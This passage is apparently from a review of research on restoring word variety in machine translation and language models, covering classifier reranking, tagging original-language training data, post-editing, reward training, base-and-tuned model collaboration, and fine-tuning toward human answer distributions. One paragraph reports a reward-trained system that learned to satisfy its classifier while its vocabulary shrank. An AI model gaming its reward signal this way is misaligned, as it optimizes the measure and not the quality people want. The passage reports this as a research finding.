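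Ploeger and colleagues chose among candidate translations explicitly for variety. They trained a classifier that distinguished original Dutch from machine-translated Dutch with 85.9% accuracy. Their translation system then produced several candidates for each English sentence, and the classifier ranked them by how likely they were to be original Dutch. When there were five candidates per sentence, the researchers sorted the 31 books into five groups by the variety of the English originals. The most varied books received the top-ranked candidate for every sentence, and the least varied received the bottom-ranked one.

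Choosing among five beam search candidates raised the average MTLD from 90.2 to 92.5, compared with 96.1 for the human translations, but lowered BLEU from 32.3 to 30.9. With 20 candidates, MTLD reached 93.3 and BLEU fell to 29.0. Beam search candidates tend to be alike, which limits how much variety this method can restore.

Sampling from the model's most probable units gave more varied candidates, but MTLD rose to 104.3, above the human level, and BLEU dropped to 21.2. COMET, a trained score that compares a translation's meaning with the source and the reference, fell from 0.824 to 0.745. The method made the translations of nearly every book more varied, including some for which ordinary machine translation was already close to the human level.

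Some of the recovered words fit well. For "The kid had no mother", the ordinary system wrote "kind" (child), while the reranked version had "joch", a less common word that the human translator also used. A native speaker inspected examples, but nobody rated the translations systematically. The drop in COMET suggests that not all of the extra variety comes from well-chosen words.

### Training on text first written in the target language

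A translation system can learn from original writing in the target language if its training examples are labeled. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, a classifier tagged the 47% of 41 million English–French training pairs whose French side looked original. The classifier had been trained on French news and on English news machine-translated into French. The translation model trained on all the pairs learned two styles, and adding the tag to a new English sentence selected the more original one.

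On a news test set originally written in English, BLEU fell from 43.9 for an ordinary model to 41.5 for a model tagged to produce the style of original text rather than translations, but people preferred the original style. French speakers who compared pairs of sentences without seeing the English found the original style more fluent 31.9% of the time and the ordinary model 26.6% of the time, and rated the rest equal. Raters who compared each translation with its source on a six-point scale gave the original style an average of 4.72 and the ordinary model 4.51. The same model tagged for the translated style had the highest BLEU, 44.6, but was less fluent than when tagged for the original style.

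The method hardly changed the variety of words, raising the type-token ratio only from 0.258 to 0.260. The gain was in idiom, as when the model rendered "tax free" as "pas imposable" (not taxable) instead of the literal "libre d'impôt". Both phrases contain ordinary words, so a count of distinct words would barely reflect the improvement. The raters agreed only weakly about fluency. The method did not improve BLEU in German, which had only about five million training pairs, and the researchers did not collect human ratings for that language.

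*A Natural Diet* (Freitag, Vilar and colleagues, 2022) developed the tagging method further. According to Ploeger and colleagues, this version sorts a large parallel corpus into natural and less natural examples by contrasting language models.

Automatic post-editing, in which a second system corrects the translation, also learns from original text. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) trained such a system to recover original sentences from versions machine-translated into English and back, so it could correct the output of any translation system. Human judges rated the corrected translations higher in all cases, but BLEU scores fell on test sets whose references were translations.

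*Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (Lai, Ploeger and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the same 31 books and added one based on rewards. The researchers first trained an ordinary English–Dutch system on 495 other books. The system then translated training sentences by sampling, and each translation received a reward based on its COMET score and a classifier's estimate of how likely it was that a human had translated it. The reward was zero if either fell below a threshold. The researchers kept the ordinary training loss at half weight so that the system would not drift too far.

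The table gives averages per book. A lower PTF (primary translation frequency) means more variety. MetricX is another trained quality score, and lower is better.

| Translation | TTR | MTLD | PTF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.153 | 96.0 | 0.817 | – |
| Ordinary system | 0.150 | 90.4 | 0.826 | 2.66 |
| Reranked samples | 0.157 | 104.3 | 0.815 | 4.86 |
| Automatic post-editing | 0.155 | 91.7 | 0.824 | 3.38 |
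| Tags, 1 million original sentences | 0.161 | 95.8 | 0.817 | 2.87 |
| Tags, 4.8 million original sentences | 0.164 | 96.8 | 0.815 | 3.05 |
| Rewards | 0.150 | 93.3 | 0.828 | 2.63 |

Tagging came closest to the human MTLD, with a moderate loss of quality. Its TTR exceeded the human figure, though, and examples suggest that some of the additional types were errors. The tagged system translated "community hikes" as "gemeenschapsfietsen" (community bicycles). It also wrote "algemeene" with a double *e*. This spelling is unusual in modern Dutch but occurs in the original Dutch books, and TTR counts it as a separate type from the modern one.

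The reward method is the only one in the table that did not lower quality. Lai and colleagues present it as making translations lexically richer without loss of accuracy, which holds for MTLD, where it closed about half of the gap to human translation, but not for TTR, which did not change. The most common translation of each word also became slightly more dominant. The method therefore seems to vary words within a passage without bringing back many of the words the system had stopped using. One of its new words, "gemeenschapshikes", keeps the English "hikes", where the human translator wrote "groepsuitstapjes" (group outings).

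Rewards can also reduce variety. When Lai and colleagues dropped the ordinary training loss, the classifier labelled 52% of the outputs as human translations instead of 33%, but TTR fell to 0.121. The system had learned what the classifier responds to, which was not a larger vocabulary. They did not ask people to rate the translations.

### Combining a base model and a tuned one

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, had a base model and its tuned version write together, to combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's quality. In a preliminary test with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, ten answers from the base model fell into 8.1 groups by meaning on average, compared with 2.6 for the tuned model. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 and the tuned model's at 7.6.

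Their method chooses one of the models to write each next word. The most successful rule works as follows:

1. If the tuned model's most likely next unit is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely next unit has a probability below a set threshold, the base model writes the next word.
3. In all other cases, the tuned model writes it.

A low probability means that several continuations are plausible, so the base model takes over at those points. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text. It contributes most near the beginning of an answer.

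Wang and colleagues plotted quality against diversity at different thresholds and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better. Across three sets of tasks and many measures, the average area was 0.40 for the combined models, 0.19 for the tuned model alone at different temperatures, and 0.26 for the best earlier method of combining models.

Choosing between the models at random is an especially useful control for judging gains in vocabulary. On one of the three sets, random choice gave an area of 0.493 on measures of word variety, almost the same as the best rule's 0.495, but on measures of meaning it scored 0.409 and the best rule 0.452. Random switching can therefore vary the wording without producing much variety of ideas, and a count of distinct words cannot distinguish it from the more careful method.

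Four expert annotators rated the careful version's answers 4.04 out of 5 for quality on one set of tasks, against 2.83 for the tuned model, and 3.83 against 3.44 on another. The reward model had scored the two about equally. The annotators also found the careful version's groups of answers more diverse 79% and 64% of the time, though they agreed only modestly with one another about diversity. They judged format and content, so their ratings do not show whether the vocabulary was larger.

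The method needs both a base model and a tuned one, and the companies behind leading chatbots rarely publish their base models. At high thresholds, answers sometimes stop too early. Pairing two tuned models instead gave almost no improvement, which suggests that the added variety came from the base model.

Prompting takes fewer resources. Wang and colleagues asked the tuned model for several answers in one conversation, so that each could differ from the last, and also tried paraphrasing the request. Neither method came close to the variety of the combined models. Prompts may do more to vary the wording within a text. In the experiment with a British editorial, asking GPT-5.0 for varied wording and natural French raised the TTR of its translation, but that was a single text. In tests by Li and colleagues, requests for a natural style had inconsistent effects, and retraining on polished references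 produced larger gains.

### Fine-tuning towards human proportions

If training on narrow examples reduces a model's variety, training on enough examples from the right people should restore it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using a measure that gives equal weight to too little variety and too much. They calculate the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical (Simpson's index), then divide the model's value by the human value.

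In the "picture" example, two human translators choose the same word with a probability of 0.365. The target for a system is a ratio of 1, where its probability of repeating a word equals the human one. A system that always writes "imagen" has a probability of 1 and a ratio of 2.7, so it is too uniform. A system that uses all four words equally often has a probability of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.68. It is too varied, since it writes "visión" five times as often as people do.

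They also prove that the gap between the two probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

where C is the probability of a match. C is an average over pairs of answers, each counting as 0 or 1. Replacing the human distribution with the model's can change such an average by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between pairs, which is twice the divergence between single answers. The two factors cancel.

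Instruction tuning reduces the divergence between the model's text and human text when its examples come from the target population, so with enough data the model's variety must approach the human level. For example, a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap in variety of at most 0.1. Preference training has no such guarantee, because its optimum can be less varied than human text however much data it uses.

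The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each model received a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys, then chose an answer. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the right ratio on every survey.

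Fine-tuning on too little data could move a model further from human variety. The smaller Qwen model started closest to human variety, but its ratio on one American survey rose to 2.2 early in fine-tuning before recovering.

Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of programs written to solve programming problems and found that the Qwen models' programs were more varied than those of human programmers, while the Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four models towards the human level. The comparison covered only programs that the computer could parse, and programs can match human variety without being correct.

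The study did not measure vocabulary or ask people to rate the output. Its theorem also covers the choice of the next word in a given context, so the same approach could work for wording. But a word that people use once in a thousand cases adds only a millionth to the probability of a match. A model could lose many such words and still have a ratio close to 1, so anyone using this method to restore rare words would also need to count them.
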